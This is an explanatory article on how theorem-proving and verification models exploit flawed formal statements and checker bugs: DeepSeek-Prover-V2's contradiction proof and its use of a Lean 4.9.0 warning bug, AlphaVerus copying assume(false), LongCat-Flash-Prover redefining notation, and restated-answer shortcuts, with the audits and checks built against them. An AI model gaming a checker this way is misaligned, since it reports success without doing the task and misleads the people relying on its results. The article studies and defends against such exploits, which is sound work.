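Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. Machine-learning researchers know the problem best from learned reward models, neural networks that grade another model's answers. Gupta and Joshi cite earlier work showing that a model trained against such a grader eventually over-optimizes it, meaning that the grades keep rising after the answers have stopped getting better.

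Proofs in ordinary language are a direct comparison with Lean, because language models have to grade them. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the company MiniMax's own article, describes how it trained its M3 model with such grading. With extra search at test time, M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Training the earlier M2 model had gone less well. The share of its proofs that the judge rated 0.7 or more but an independent scorer rated 0.3 or less rose from 2.9% to 8.0% during training. The proofs also nearly tripled in length, most acquired headings such as "Step 1", and some replaced the hard part with "it can be shown". For M3, MiniMax used several judges and took the lowest score.

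None of those tricks would work on Lean, which ignores style and rejects proofs with missing steps. More importantly, a learned judge's weakness can apply to every problem at once. In another case Gupta and Joshi review, the judge was susceptible to stock opening phrases, and 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". By contrast, a proof from contradictory hypotheses works only on statements whose hypotheses are contradictory. On a fixed pool of statements, exploits can therefore raise the success rate by at most the share of statements with an exploitable flaw, and that share doesn't grow as the prover changes.

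Lean's exactness also has a disadvantage, because it makes flawed statements reliable to exploit. If a statement's hypotheses contradict each other, Lean accepts a valid proof from them every time. An exploit's reliability affected training in experiments reported in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), where a checker wrongly accepted answers containing a trigger word. When one trigger worked every time, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, the damage was slower and less complete, and at 50% the model did not exploit it.

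The problem is also hard to notice from the training data. Moya and colleagues prove that a record of prompts, answers and checker verdicts looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, because correctness never influences the record. No method can therefore guarantee detection from the record alone, but heuristics can still help. MiniMax could watch for longer proofs and repeated headings. A Lean developer could look for proofs that derive `False` from the hypotheses, although ordinary proofs by contradiction do that too.

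### What works against learning

The best reason to doubt that provers learn to look for flaws is that most accepted proofs may well come from faithful statements, and the proofs that exploit flaws have little in common: one needs natural-number subtraction, another a period of zero, a third the choice p = 1. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines the closest parallel to a fixed pool of flawed theorems, an existing collection of programming tasks in which some tests let wrong programs pass. As Gupta and Joshi summarize the result, the faulty tests raised the training reward by about 8 points and left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. Although training rewarded the wrongly accepted code, the amount of it didn't grow over 800 steps.

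The parallel with programming models isn't exact, because a prover can read the statement and may recognize a flaw, whereas a programming model often can't see the tests. Trying an exploit also takes little effort in Lean. The `first` command lets a proof list several methods and uses the first one that works, so a prover can try for a contradiction and continue with the intended mathematics if that fails. Some habits could transfer between statements. For example, setting a variable to 0 in each hypothesis and simplifying is a reasonable way to start a proof, and it exposes several of the flaws described earlier.

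Many versions of GRPO also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. This should slow all learning, including the learning of exploits. When He and colleagues made their penalty five times as strong, it prevented the loss of variety that had lowered success rates over many attempts, but the model did not improve substantially on the starting model. The penalty also protects any exploits that the starting model picked up during expert iteration. Moya and colleagues show that such a penalty can't guarantee fewer wrong answers without also sacrificing correct ones, because it contains no information about which answers are correct.

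Dilution is weakest when the prover solves few faithful problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the coding experiments where models could alter their own graders, cheating returned most readily after early failures, when legitimate reward was scarce. For a prover, scarce legitimate reward corresponds to a low f, which is also when selection is strongest.

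## Which training runs and released provers are reported to have done this?

In the best-known case, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved a miniF2F theorem by using a contradiction that a translation error had put into the hypotheses. This single proof doesn't establish that training taught the model to exploit wrong statements. Developers have seen models learn related tricks during training, but those models could write or change part of the formal text that defined the task. An ordinary prover has to find a flaw in a statement that somebody else wrote.

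### A fourth root that equals 1

The theorem is mathd_algebra_275, whose exponent of 1/4 rounds down to 0. The original exercise gives (⁴√11)^(3x − 3) = 1/5 and asks for (⁴√11)^(6x + 2). Since 6x + 2 = 2(3x − 3) + 8 and (⁴√11)⁸ = 11², the answer is (1/5)² × 11² = 121/25.

Mert Ünsal, who worked on a rival model called Kimina-Prover, posted his team's Lean version in the thread that Rute had started about ProverBench. Here it is with a one-line proof that Thomas Zhu supplied:

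```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by
  norm_num at h
```

Sébastien Gouëzel pointed out that the exponent is rounded to 0, so the supposed fourth root is 11⁰, or 1. Every power of 1 is 1, so the hypothesis `h` becomes 1 = 1/5. When the tactic `norm_num`, which evaluates numerical expressions, reduces `h` to a falsehood, Lean closes the goal.

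The same error makes the conclusion equivalent to 1 = 121/25, which is false for every x, so the theorem can only be proved from the contradiction in `h`. The intended calculation fails because it relies on the eighth power of ⁴√11 being 121, but here it is 1. Any accepted proof of this theorem is a statement exploit, whatever the model was trying to do.

Zhu reported that Kimina-Prover hadn't proved the theorem but that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had, using `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the current goal with `False`. He suggested that DeepSeek's model "may have learned to recognize and exploit some formalization errors" during reinforcement learning.

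A prover that had never seen a flawed statement in training could find this proof by chance. The use of `exfalso` suggests that the model had abandoned the stated goal and was trying to derive a contradiction, but people routinely use `exfalso` in ordinary proofs by contradiction, so the model could have learned it from human-written Lean. The contradiction is also easy to find, because simplifying a hypothesis is a normal way to start a proof, and here one call to `norm_num` finishes it.

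It could also have had many chances to do so, because DeepSeek allowed up to 8,192 attempts per miniF2F problem. If a model simplifies `h` in one attempt out of a thousand, it has a 3% chance of finding the proof in 32 attempts and a better than 99.9% chance in 8,192. Zhu didn't say how many attempts the proof took.

Kimina-Prover's failure shows that strong provers don't find the contradiction automatically, but it doesn't settle whether Zhu's idea is right, because Kimina-Prover was also trained by reinforcement learning. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) describes a large-scale reinforcement learning pipeline that started from Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model, and reports a miniF2F score of 80.7% with 8,192 attempts per problem. If training with checker rewards were enough to teach a prover to look for contradictions, Kimina-Prover should have learned to do so too. The two models also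 differ in their training data and style of reasoning, and a different result on one theorem can't show which of these factors explains it.

A better test would compare checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from before and after reinforcement learning. Each would get the same number of attempts at a set of flawed theorems and at faithful theorems that were about as hard for the earlier checkpoint. If the success rate rose much more on the flawed theorems, that would support Zhu's idea. The thread contains one proof from one finished model, which doesn't justify a claim much stronger than his "may have".

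The case is clearer evidence about benchmark maintenance. Harmonic, the company behind the prover Aristotle, had already fixed the exponent in its own version of miniF2F. Ünsal believed his team's version included all of Harmonic's fixes and more, but it still contained this error. His team merged Zhu's correction the same day. Rute was a little surprised that DeepSeek had released a benchmark as flawed as ProverBench, since DeepSeek's 2024 prover paper had described tests for false and contradictory statements.

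### Other published proofs

At least two other published proofs are of the same kind. One is OpenAI's 2022 proof of mathd_train_algebra_217, the theorem with the mistyped function, so this kind of success predates the current generation of models. The other uses the contradictory hypotheses in the CombiBench problem about an infinite word.

In all three cases, someone happened to read a proof or a statement closely, so the cases show that provers exploit wrong statements but not how often. The sample also probably favors contradictions, which are easy to spot. A proof that derives `False` from an algebra exercise looks odd even to a reader who hasn't checked the translation. When the formal statement covers only half of what the problem asked, the proof can look like normal mathematics.

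The 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also exploited a bug in Lean 4.9.0, according to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026). Those proofs were invalid, so they aren't evidence of how the model treats wrong statements. Zhu's one-line proof shows that mathd_algebra_275 can be proved without a bug.

### AlphaVerus, 2024

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) gives a more detailed account of a self-improving system, this one for software verification. The system writes programs in Rust together with proofs that they are correct, and a tool called Verus checks the proofs. Each verified program has a specification, which states what the program must do, an implementation, and annotations that help Verus prove that the implementation meets the specification. The specification plays the same role as a formal statement in Lean. If it leaves out a requirement, Verus cannot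 detect the omission.

Very few Verus programs existed to learn from, so Aggarwal and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, translate programs from an older verification language called Dafny. Their loop works as follows:

1. The model writes 256 candidate translations of each Dafny program, and Verus checks them.
2. If none passes, the model repairs the candidates using Verus's error messages. A tree search concentrates on the versions with the most verified functions and the fewest errors.
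3. A "critique" stage discards translations that passed Verus but appear to be wrong.
4. The remaining programs join a pool of examples. In the next round, the model's prompts include a random selection from this pool.

The model's weights never change, so this isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. But as in expert iteration, whatever the checker accepts in one round affects the next round.

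Unlike most provers, the model in *AlphaVerus* writes the specification as well as the proof, so it can make its own task easier. One of the paper's programs removes duplicates from a sorted list. Its specification has three requirements: the output must be strictly increasing, every number in the output must occur in the input, and every number in the input must occur in the output. If a translation omitted the third requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass, because the first two restrict only the numbers in the output and an empty list has none.

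The critique stage has three filters. One searches the text for a short list of suspicious constructs. Another asks a language model several times whether the translation matches the Dafny original, and rejects it if enough answers are negative. The third is an "exploit model", which makes 32 attempts to satisfy the specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If any of these programs passes Verus, the specification is too weak and the filter discards the translation.

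Aggarwal and colleagues then ran the loop on 100 Dafny programs without the critique stage. The model appeared to translate a large fraction of them, mainly because it had learned to write `assume(false)`, a debugging command that makes Verus take a falsehood as given, after which any implementation passes. The model first used the command in a single program. That program entered the pool and began to appear in prompts as an example of success. The model copied it, and soon the command was in every program. Aggarwal and colleagues call this a "snowballing effect".

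This is strong evidence that a self-improving loop can amplify one bad example. But `assume(false)` is closer to Lean's `sorry` than to a misformalization, because it lets a wrong program pass even when the specification is perfect. After Aggarwal and colleagues blocked the command, the model began to leave small gaps in the specifications or to write trivial ones. It also found rarer debugging features, including one that permits infinite loops, which lets a function satisfy any specification of its result by never returning. The paper gives examples of these later exploits but doesn't report how often they occurred.

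The full run, with all the filters on, ended with 247 accepted translations and 579 "exploit pairs", each a specification and a trivial program that Verus accepted for it. There may be fewer than 579 faulty specifications, since the exploit model could exploit the same one several times. Still, specifications with trivial solutions were common enough to produce hundreds of examples, even while the filters kept them out of the translation prompts.

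### Two reinforcement learning runs

In *AlphaVerus*, the failure spread through prompts, not through changes to the model's weights. *FormaRL* (2025) reports a similar failure in a model whose weights were trained by reinforcement learning. This model is an autoformalizer, which writes formal statements but doesn't prove them. It earns a reward only if its statement compiles and a language model judges the statement consistent with the informal problem.

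The developers removed each condition in turn. Without the consistency check, the model quickly learned to give the same simple statement for every problem, because that statement always compiled. Without the compilation check, it learned to copy sentences from the informal problem into its answer, which satisfied the judge but wasn't formalization. The developers found no evidence that the model had learned to fool the judge when both checks were on, since its pass rate was not significantly higher with the language-model judge than with manual review.

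The most direct report from a training run is *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026). The reward required Lean to accept the file and the text of the target theorem to remain unchanged, but the prover could edit everything around the theorem. It could add commands, lemmas and "instances", which tell Lean how to interpret notation for a given type. Such additions can change what a theorem means without changing its text. For example, a new instance could define ≤ on the natural numbers so that a ≤ b is always true.

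The developers report that these loopholes caused "severe reward hacking issues". They wrote a parser that checks the structure of each submitted file for forbidden components, repaired the reward and resumed training from step 80. Pass-rate curves from training showed that this largely suppressed the cheating. They also compared a checkpoint from step 100 of the faulty run with one from step 96 of the repaired run, using 1,024 training problems and several layers of checks. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 lacks a comparison of this kind, although this one concerns a different kind of exploit. *GAR* reports something similar from experiments in which provers could earn reward for changing the assigned theorem.

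These runs leave little doubt that models can learn to exploit a checker's verdict fairly quickly. But each of the main tricks works on nearly every problem. `assume(false)` makes any program pass, and a stock formal statement compiles whatever the informal problem was. Once a model finds such a trick, it can earn rewards with it on later problems too. The contradiction in mathd_algebra_275 helps with only one theorem, so training has far fewer chances to reinforce its use.

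### Leaving the answer blank

One flaw does affect a large class of statements in the same way. Many competition problems ask for an answer, such as all real x with x² = 4. Most formal benchmarks write the known answer into the theorem, and the prover only has to prove that it is correct. A harder format leaves an empty slot for the answer. The prover has to fill the slot and then prove the completed theorem, and it can take a shortcut:

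```lean
abbrev solution : Set ℝ := {x | x ^ 2 = 4}

theorem find_x : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = solution := by
  rfl
```

The expected answer is the set containing 2 and −2. The prover instead defined the solution as "the set of all x with x² = 4", and `rfl` proves that the two sides are equal by definition. The proof is valid and the answer is true, but a teacher would give it no marks because it only repeats the question. Lean has no built-in rule that an answer must be more explicit than the condition it satisfies.

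*Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in Goedel-Prover-V2, a released open Lean prover. Human experts had rewritten two competition benchmarks, miniF2F and FIMO, to leave the answers blank. When given such problems directly, the prover frequently copied the problem's condition into the blank. In fimo_2009_algebra_p3, the copied set was identical to the one in the theorem, so `rfl` closed the goal. The team saw the same behavior when a general language model had to find the answer and rewrite the statement in a single step. They checked the results by hand to exclude these proofs but don't say how many there were.

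After that check, Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 57 of the 244 miniF2F problems. It solved 201 when another model worked out the answer first and the prover received an ordinary theorem. Liu and colleagues think the prover struggles with blank answers because it wasn't trained on them. If they are right, it found the shortcut without practicing this format, so a trained model's use of the shortcut isn't enough to show that reinforcement learning taught it. The low score also suggests that if someone did train a prover on blank answers, legitimate successes would be rare at first and much of the reward could come from the shortcut.

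In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state that the shortcut causes reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and they use the x² = 4 example to explain it. The claim is plausible as a prediction, but it is a single sentence in their review of earlier work, with no experiment or citation to support it. Their own training couldn't have tested it because they blocked the shortcut from the start.

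The shortcut works on almost any problem that asks for a set or a formula, so a prover that found it once could keep using it.

Lin and colleagues restrict the prover's answers to stop it from restating a condition such as x² = 4 as its answer. Another model first proposes several candidates, and the prover chooses among them. The prover may add an answer of its own only if all the candidates are integers or finite decimals, and its own answer must be one too. So when all the candidates are wrong, the prover can't suggest 1/3, √2 or a set of solutions.

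### A prover rewarded for exploiting flaws

The restriction doesn't help if the theorem around the slot is wrong. Lin and colleagues deliberately reward their prover for exploiting one kind of error in the theorem, because the exploit flags a faulty translation. The prover lists the answers it expects its proof to work for, and Lean tests the first two. A correctly formatted output gets a reward of 0.1 if no answer passes, 1 if one does, and 2 if the same proof works for two different answers. They selected training problems with a single correct answer, so two accepted answers mean that the formal statement is wrong.

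One of their examples asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The autoformalizer left out the 4 and required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepts both 3 and 6. A prover could also exploit this reward by listing 2 and 2.00 as two answers, so the developers use algebra software to check that the answers are mathematically different.

This is close to an experiment on whether training can make a prover better at exploiting statements it is given. The smaller of the two trained provers started from Kimina-Prover-Distill-1.7B. Lin and colleagues tested both versions on statements with eight candidate answers, one of them correct:

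| Prover | Statements with an accepted answer | Statements with two accepted answers | Second column as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1% | 0.7% | 9% |
| After training | 35.8% | 4.0% | 11% |

The share of statements exposed as wrong rose almost sixfold, but the share with any accepted answer rose more than fourfold. Much of the gain is therefore unrelated to flaws in the statements. The original model often altered the theorem, which disqualified its proofs, and it rarely did so after training. The comparison also combines the effects of reinforcement learning and an earlier round of fine-tuning on worked examples.

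Lin and colleagues also compare their small prover with Leanstral 1.5, a much larger one that they didn't train. Under the same rules, Leanstral found an accepted answer for 34.0% of the statements and exposed 1.9% as wrong, while their prover found an accepted answer for 35.7% and exposed 2.7%. They credit their reward for the difference, which may be right, but the two models differ in many other ways. The measured effect of training is modest, even with a double reward for exploits that an ordinary prover doesn't get.

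The results give stronger support to the argument about selection. Three open autoformalizers translated the problems, and each prover made 10 attempts per statement. With the larger trained prover and statements built from the correct answer, 9.6% of the MATH-500 statements that had any accepted answer had two answers pass. For the three AIME contests from 2024 to 2026, the count was 21 of 28, calculated from the percentages. The prover could solve very few faithful AIME problems, so wrong statements made up most of its successes. The numbers are small, and this prover was trained to find such flaws, but the pattern matches the selection formula's prediction for hard problems.

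Flaws were much rarer with a stronger autoformalizer. When GPT-5.6 Sol translated the problems, the two provers together exposed errors in 11 of 626. All these figures are minimums, because a wrong statement may still allow only one answer, and a prover may miss a second answer when there is one.

### Precautions without a reported exploit

Several developers describe filters that would remove some exploitable statements. *Seed-Prover* (2025), a report on the prover of the same name, describes excluding problems that the model proves in more than a quarter of its attempts, and raising both difficulty and "problem quality" as training proceeds. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), which covers the next version, reports a similar filter that drops any problem the model proves more than three times in a light preliminary test. *Spark-Prover-X1* (2025) describes dropping "incorrect and simple theorems"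 before fine-tuning.

A theorem like mathd_algebra_275 could fail any of these tests if the model found its contradiction often enough. But the stated purpose of the filter in *Seed-Prover 1.5* is to concentrate on problems hard enough to learn from, which a developer might want even if every statement were faithful. Aristotle's filter for nontriviality is equally ambiguous. Such precautions show that developers expect some of their statements to be useless for training, but they aren't evidence that a prover exploited any of those statements.

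*Leanabell-Prover-V2* was trained by reinforcement learning on statements from Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, one of the three autoformalizers that Lin and colleagues tested. Their provers found an accepted answer for 43.7% of its statements and two accepted answers for 6.5%, so about 15% of the provable statements were demonstrably wrong. That rate doesn't apply directly to Leanabell-Prover-V2, because its training problems were different and its developers kept only statements within a certain range of difficulty. Still, at least one of the few thousand statements they kept very likely had an exploitable flaw. Determining whether the prover used such flaws, and whether it got better at using them, would require checking the accepted proofs from that run.

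## How does this differ from fooling the proof checker?

In a statement exploit, the prover gives a valid proof of a wrong formal statement. In a checker exploit, the statement may be correct, but the checking software accepts an invalid proof. A prover can also alter its assigned statement and validly prove a different theorem. Any of these exploits gets the same reward as a real proof if the pipeline misses it. Fixing a checker bug removes it for every problem, but someone has to find and correct wrong statements one at a time.

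DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which proved mathd_algebra_275 from a false hypothesis, also produced the best-documented checker exploit. The two kinds of exploit are easy to confuse because Lean users found examples of both within a week of the model's release.

### Thirteen extra problems

Ren and colleagues published their first report on the model at the end of April 2025. The large version, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of PutnamBench's 658 problems. The earlier provers in their comparison solved at most 8.

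In a passage headed "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", Ren and colleagues reported a surprising result: the small version, with 7 billion parameters, had solved 13 problems that the large one hadn't, which raised the combined total to 62. It solved them in the mode where the model writes a proof without reasoning first. They noticed that the small model often used two Mathlib items about the sizes of sets that didn't appear in the large model's proofs. They took this for a useful technique and printed two of the proofs in an appendix.

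In hindsight, the scores in the report already looked odd:

| Version | PutnamBench, 32 attempts | PutnamBench, 128 attempts | PutnamBench, 1,024 attempts | ProofNet, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no reasoning | 11 | 15 | 23 | 24.7% |
| Small, with reasoning | 9 | 10 | 11 | 29.6% |
| Large, no reasoning | 9 | 11 | 16 | 31.2% |
| Large, with reasoning | 22 | 33 | 49 | 37.1% |

With 1,024 attempts, reasoning before writing a proof tripled the large model's PutnamBench score but halved the small model's. On ProofNet's textbook exercises, reasoning helped both models, and the small model without reasoning scored lowest.

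### Three proofs that proved nothing

On 1 May, Wang Jingting pointed out in a Zulip Chat Archive thread about the model that neither printed proof seemed to establish anything difficult. Both relied on a tactic that searches Mathlib for a lemma that fits the current goal, which people use while drafting a proof. If the search fails, the tactic leaves a placeholder equivalent to `sorry`, so the proof is incomplete. Rute added that one proof ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Marco Dos Santos ran that proof through the checking server that the Kimina team uses, which classed it as incomplete, and Pietro Monticone got the same result for both proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used.

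Monticone also found a third case among DeepSeek's released solutions to the validation half of miniF2F. The theorem says that if n nonnegative numbers have product 1, their sum is at least n. The formal statement is correct. The proof tries to use the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but it leaves the key step to the search tactic, and that step is false as written. It raises a product to the power 1/m, where m is a natural number, so the exponent rounds down to 0 whenever m is at least 2. The step then compares the mean of arbitrary nonnegative numbers with 1, which gives an inequality that doesn't hold in general. The pipeline accepted this proof as well as the one for mathd_algebra_275, which the same rounding had made trivial to prove.

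These three proofs, two from PutnamBench and one from miniF2F, are the invalid ones identified in the thread. Deming Xu searched the 439 released miniF2F solutions and found the tactic in only one file.

The cause was an old Lean version combined with a lenient pipeline. Lean normally warns when a theorem depends on a placeholder. In certain proofs, Lean 4.9.0 suppressed this warning and any later errors, and silently left the theorem out of its records. The proof never reached the kernel, so the kernel could not reject it. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous DeepSeek prover and on early parts of this one, said that the previous pipeline relied on warning messages and that the new one should use the same mechanism. If Lean printed no warning or error, the attempt counted as a success.

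Patrick Massot objected when Rute briefly called this a soundness bug, a term that Lean users reserve for a flaw in the kernel. He thought the main fault was that the pipeline didn't confirm that the kernel had accepted the proof. The users who tested the bug found it only in Lean versions up to 4.12.0, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the fix to 4.20.0, perhaps because the investigation revealed a separate bug in 4.19.0.

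A newer Lean would have prevented the problem, but upgrading can break existing proofs. When one user reran the released miniF2F solutions in Lean 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because library theorems had been renamed. Developers therefore have a reason to stay with an old version while their data and tools depend on it.

### 49, 47 and 62

The large model's PutnamBench score later fell from 49 to 47 because of mistakes in the formal statements, not because of the checker bug. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the leaderboard, ran all 49 proofs through a stricter checker called SafeVerify, and all passed. He then read the proofs alongside informal solutions and found that two of the formal statements had small mistakes that made the problems much easier than intended. He sent DeepSeek corrected versions, and on 3 June he announced a new total of 47 out of 657. The leaderboard in *Pythagoras-Prover*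 (2026) lists this figure.

So errors in the formal statements led to the correction to the headline score, and a person had to read the proofs to find those errors. Tsoukalas still considered the model a major advance and its proofs more complex than those in earlier submissions.

DeepSeek revised its paper in July 2025. According to the pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, who posts as GasStationManager, the revision acknowledges that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and reports no such behavior by the large one. Nobody in the thread said how many of the small model's 13 extra solutions were valid, so the combined total of 62 is unreliable and has no agreed replacement.

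A later experiment suggests that the losses could be large. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* reports an audit of the small model's new attempts at PutnamBench. With ordinary sampling, the audit removed 4 apparently successful proofs at 32 attempts per problem and 8 at 128. The first DeepSeek report had credited the small model, in its mode without reasoning, with 11 and 15 successes at those budgets. The experiments differ, but roughly, this would mean that more than a third of the successes were invalid at 32 attempts and just over half at 128. When a tree search guided the attempts, the audit removed 11 and 19 proofs. The search concentrated on branches whose proofs compiled, which might favor invalid ones, but the paper doesn't attribute the higher counts to the search.

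According to Rute, DeepSeek's revised paper also shows the model exploiting contradictory hypotheses in a CombiBench problem about an infinite word. That proof is valid, so the same model produced both kinds of exploit, and its developers eventually reported both.

### Did the model discover the bug?

Rute first thought that an AI agent had probably found and exploited a subtle bug in Lean. Zhu disagreed. While testing the miniF2F proof in a newer Lean version, he had found the separate bug in 4.19.0, which affects the command that lists a theorem's axioms. He thought it was a coincidence that one proof had led to both bugs. He believed the model had simply written the search tactic at some point and the pipeline had accepted it, a kind of cheating that happens all the time in reinforcement learning.

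Rute replied that if this were true, the tactic should have appeared everywhere, because it would have solved every problem. Leni Aniva suggested that DeepSeek hadn't trained the model long enough.

Zhu then ran more tests and found that a failed search did normally produce a warning in Lean 4.9.0. The warning disappeared only if the proof also had another, unrelated feature, which the set-size functions singled out by Ren and colleagues could supply. That answers Rute's objection, since the tactic alone wasn't enough to suppress the warning. An accident is also less likely, because the small model had introduced these functions "completely out of the blue", in Zhu's words, in a problem that didn't need them. On 2 May he took back much of what he had said and wrote that he now thought the model really had discovered and exploited the bug. He still called this a kind of skill discovery, though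 the skill was exploiting the proving environment.

The model may have found the combination by chance the first time, but reward is the obvious explanation for why it kept using it. Xin hadn't seen the search tactic in any proof by the previous prover, which used the same checking method, so the habit was new. *LeanTree* (2025) similarly suggests that the small model might have learned the exploit while the large one didn't, which would explain why the small one did better on problems involving cardinal numbers. GasStationManager expected any prover trained by reinforcement learning to behave this way, because the training treats every accepted proof as correct.

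This is better evidence of learning than the single proof of mathd_algebra_275, because the pattern was frequent, specific and mathematically pointless. Like `assume(false)` in *AlphaVerus*, the exploit also works on any statement, even a false one. But the evidence still comes from finished models, with no count of such proofs at different stages of training.

It isn't clear which stage of training caused the small model's unusual results. DeepSeek credits reinforcement learning in its heading, but Ren and colleagues describe that stage as improving the mode with reasoning, and the results came from the mode without it. Proofs in that mode came from expert iteration, where accepting one bad proof is enough to put an exploit into the training text.

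The invalid miniF2F proof may have entered the training data in this way. GasStationManager suspected that the large model had written it, because the model's revised results table lists 17 solved problems in the relevant category instead of 18. But according to the original report, DeepSeek collected most of its validation results in an earlier stage, when a 7-billion-parameter prover searched for the proofs. The large model's additional attempts solved only two more problems, both in a different category. If the released file dates from that earlier stage, the pipeline had probably already added the invalid proof to the fine-tuning data. The large model was fine-tuned on proofs from the same stage and apparently didn't learn to produce such proofs, so exposure to a few bad examples can't fully explain the behavior.

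### Changing the theorem

A prover that writes a whole Lean file can rewrite the assigned theorem, as in *GAR*, or change the theorem's meaning by adding code elsewhere in the file, as in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*.

Xu posted a demonstration in the DeepSeek thread. A few lines at the top of his file redefine the square-root notation as a function that returns its input unchanged. The theorem below appears to state that 2 equals its own square root, and Lean accepts a one-word proof. The kernel is right to accept it, because the theorem actually states that 2 equals 2.

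GasStationManager ran the file through SafeVerify, which reported that the theorem didn't match the required one. SafeVerify takes two files, a target with the original statement and the prover's submission. It compares the statements after Lean has translated them into its internal language, where a redefined symbol no longer looks like the original.

An altered statement is easy to mistake for a misformalization because Lean has verified the wrong theorem in both cases. The prover introduces the mistake when it alters a statement, whereas a misformalization comes from the translator.

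### What stricter checks can catch

In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) went through the available checks and noted which would have exposed the invalid proofs. The table combines his assessment with the two other kinds of failure:

| Check | DeepSeek's invalid proofs | Altered statement | Wrong original statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile the file and look for warnings | Missed in Lean 4.9.0 | Missed | Missed |
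| List the theorem's axioms | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Replay the compiled file through the kernel | Missed if used alone | Missed | Missed |
| Compare with a trusted statement, and also check axioms and replay | Caught | Caught | Missed |

Axiom inspection normally exposes a placeholder, because most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms and a placeholder adds another. With DeepSeek's miniF2F proof, the check worked instead because Lean 4.9.0 reported that no such theorem existed. But a bug that Zhu found in Lean 4.19.0 made the check report no axioms for a theorem that contained a placeholder, although Lean still displayed an error when compiling the file. Zhu's interim advice was to look for errors as well as inspect the axioms, because each check could catch problems that the other missed.

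**Kernel replay**, usually done with lean4checker, takes the theorems from a compiled file and checks them again from scratch. Rute called it the gold standard in general, but pointed out that it would have missed this bug if used alone, because Lean had never added the bad theorem to the compiled file.

**Comparison with the original statement** closes that gap. SafeVerify is based on lean4checker, but it also requires every theorem in the target file to appear in the submission with the same statement and no axioms beyond the standard ones. When GasStationManager ran it on DeepSeek's released miniF2F solutions, it rejected the bad proof because the required theorem was missing. One other file ran out of memory while compiling but passed later on a larger machine. He had made the target files by deleting the proofs from DeepSeek's own solutions, which he admitted wasn't the safest practice.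 If DeepSeek's prover had altered a statement, the target would have contained the altered version too.

Comparator, the tool from Lean's manual, works on the same principle. Its sandbox matters because a Lean file can run programs while it compiles. Xu suggested that a prover might tamper with the checking software. Nobody in the thread had seen a model do this, and Zhu first thought it very unlikely because such code wouldn't appear in the training data. Alex Meiburg replied that the underlying language model had certainly seen Lean code that communicates with the operating system, and Zhu accepted the point.

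None of these tools catches a statement exploit, because none of them checks whether the original statement is correct. For mathd_algebra_275, SafeVerify would compare the submission with a target whose exponent also rounds down to 0. The two match, the proof uses no suspicious axioms, and the kernel accepts it every time it is replayed. Strict checking can even increase the share of accepted proofs that are statement exploits, because it removes invalid proofs and these exploits are valid.

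### The ProofGate audit

By 2026, the proofs in several public releases passed these checks. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from the 72-billion-parameter Kimina-Prover. They checked each proof with the version of Mathlib that its prover's developers had used. No proof contained a placeholder, and all 635 passed a check that allows Lean's standard axioms and those needed to trust its compiler.

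Under a stricter rule that allows only the standard axioms, all 438 DeepSeek proofs passed, as did 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs. The other 11 used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result as proof. Those proofs may still be correct, but a user has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Rute had warned in the DeepSeek thread that careless use of the tactic can prove `False`.

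The clean result for DeepSeek doesn't contradict what Lean users found in 2025. The original release had 439 solutions, and DeepSeek later withdrew the invalid one, leaving 438. The audit also didn't cover the small model's PutnamBench proofs, where most of the known problems were. The perfect pass rate at the kernel level concerns only the proofs, and Yang and colleagues scored separately how well the statements matched their informal sources.

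Goedel-Prover-V2 couldn't be audited because the files released as its miniF2F proofs contained only the benchmark's statements, each with the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof.

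## How much do wrong statements distort reported success rates?

A wrong formal statement can raise or lower a prover's score. The prover gets credit for proving a trivial statement even though it may be unable to solve the intended problem, and even a perfect prover fails on a false one. Because these errors can offset each other, a benchmark with many of them can still produce a roughly correct score, so researchers have to measure the net effect.

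The test half of miniF2F has 244 problems, so each one counts for 0.41 percentage points. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score of 88.9% corresponds to 217 solved problems. A few wrong statements are enough to reverse the order of two provers whose scores differ by one percentage point.

### Counting the errors

Estimates of the share of miniF2F problems with a fault range from 3% to about half, mostly because researchers count different things. For *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the Lean and English versions of all 488 problems by hand. They found 16 Lean statements (3%) that can't be proved, 88 that simplify the problem and 81 that simplify it "excessively". If these groups don't overlap, they make up 38% of the benchmark, close to the paper's own figure of about 40% of formal statements with an error. In *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*,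 Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025) report discrepancies between the Lean and English versions of about half the problems, though some of those are faults in the English text.

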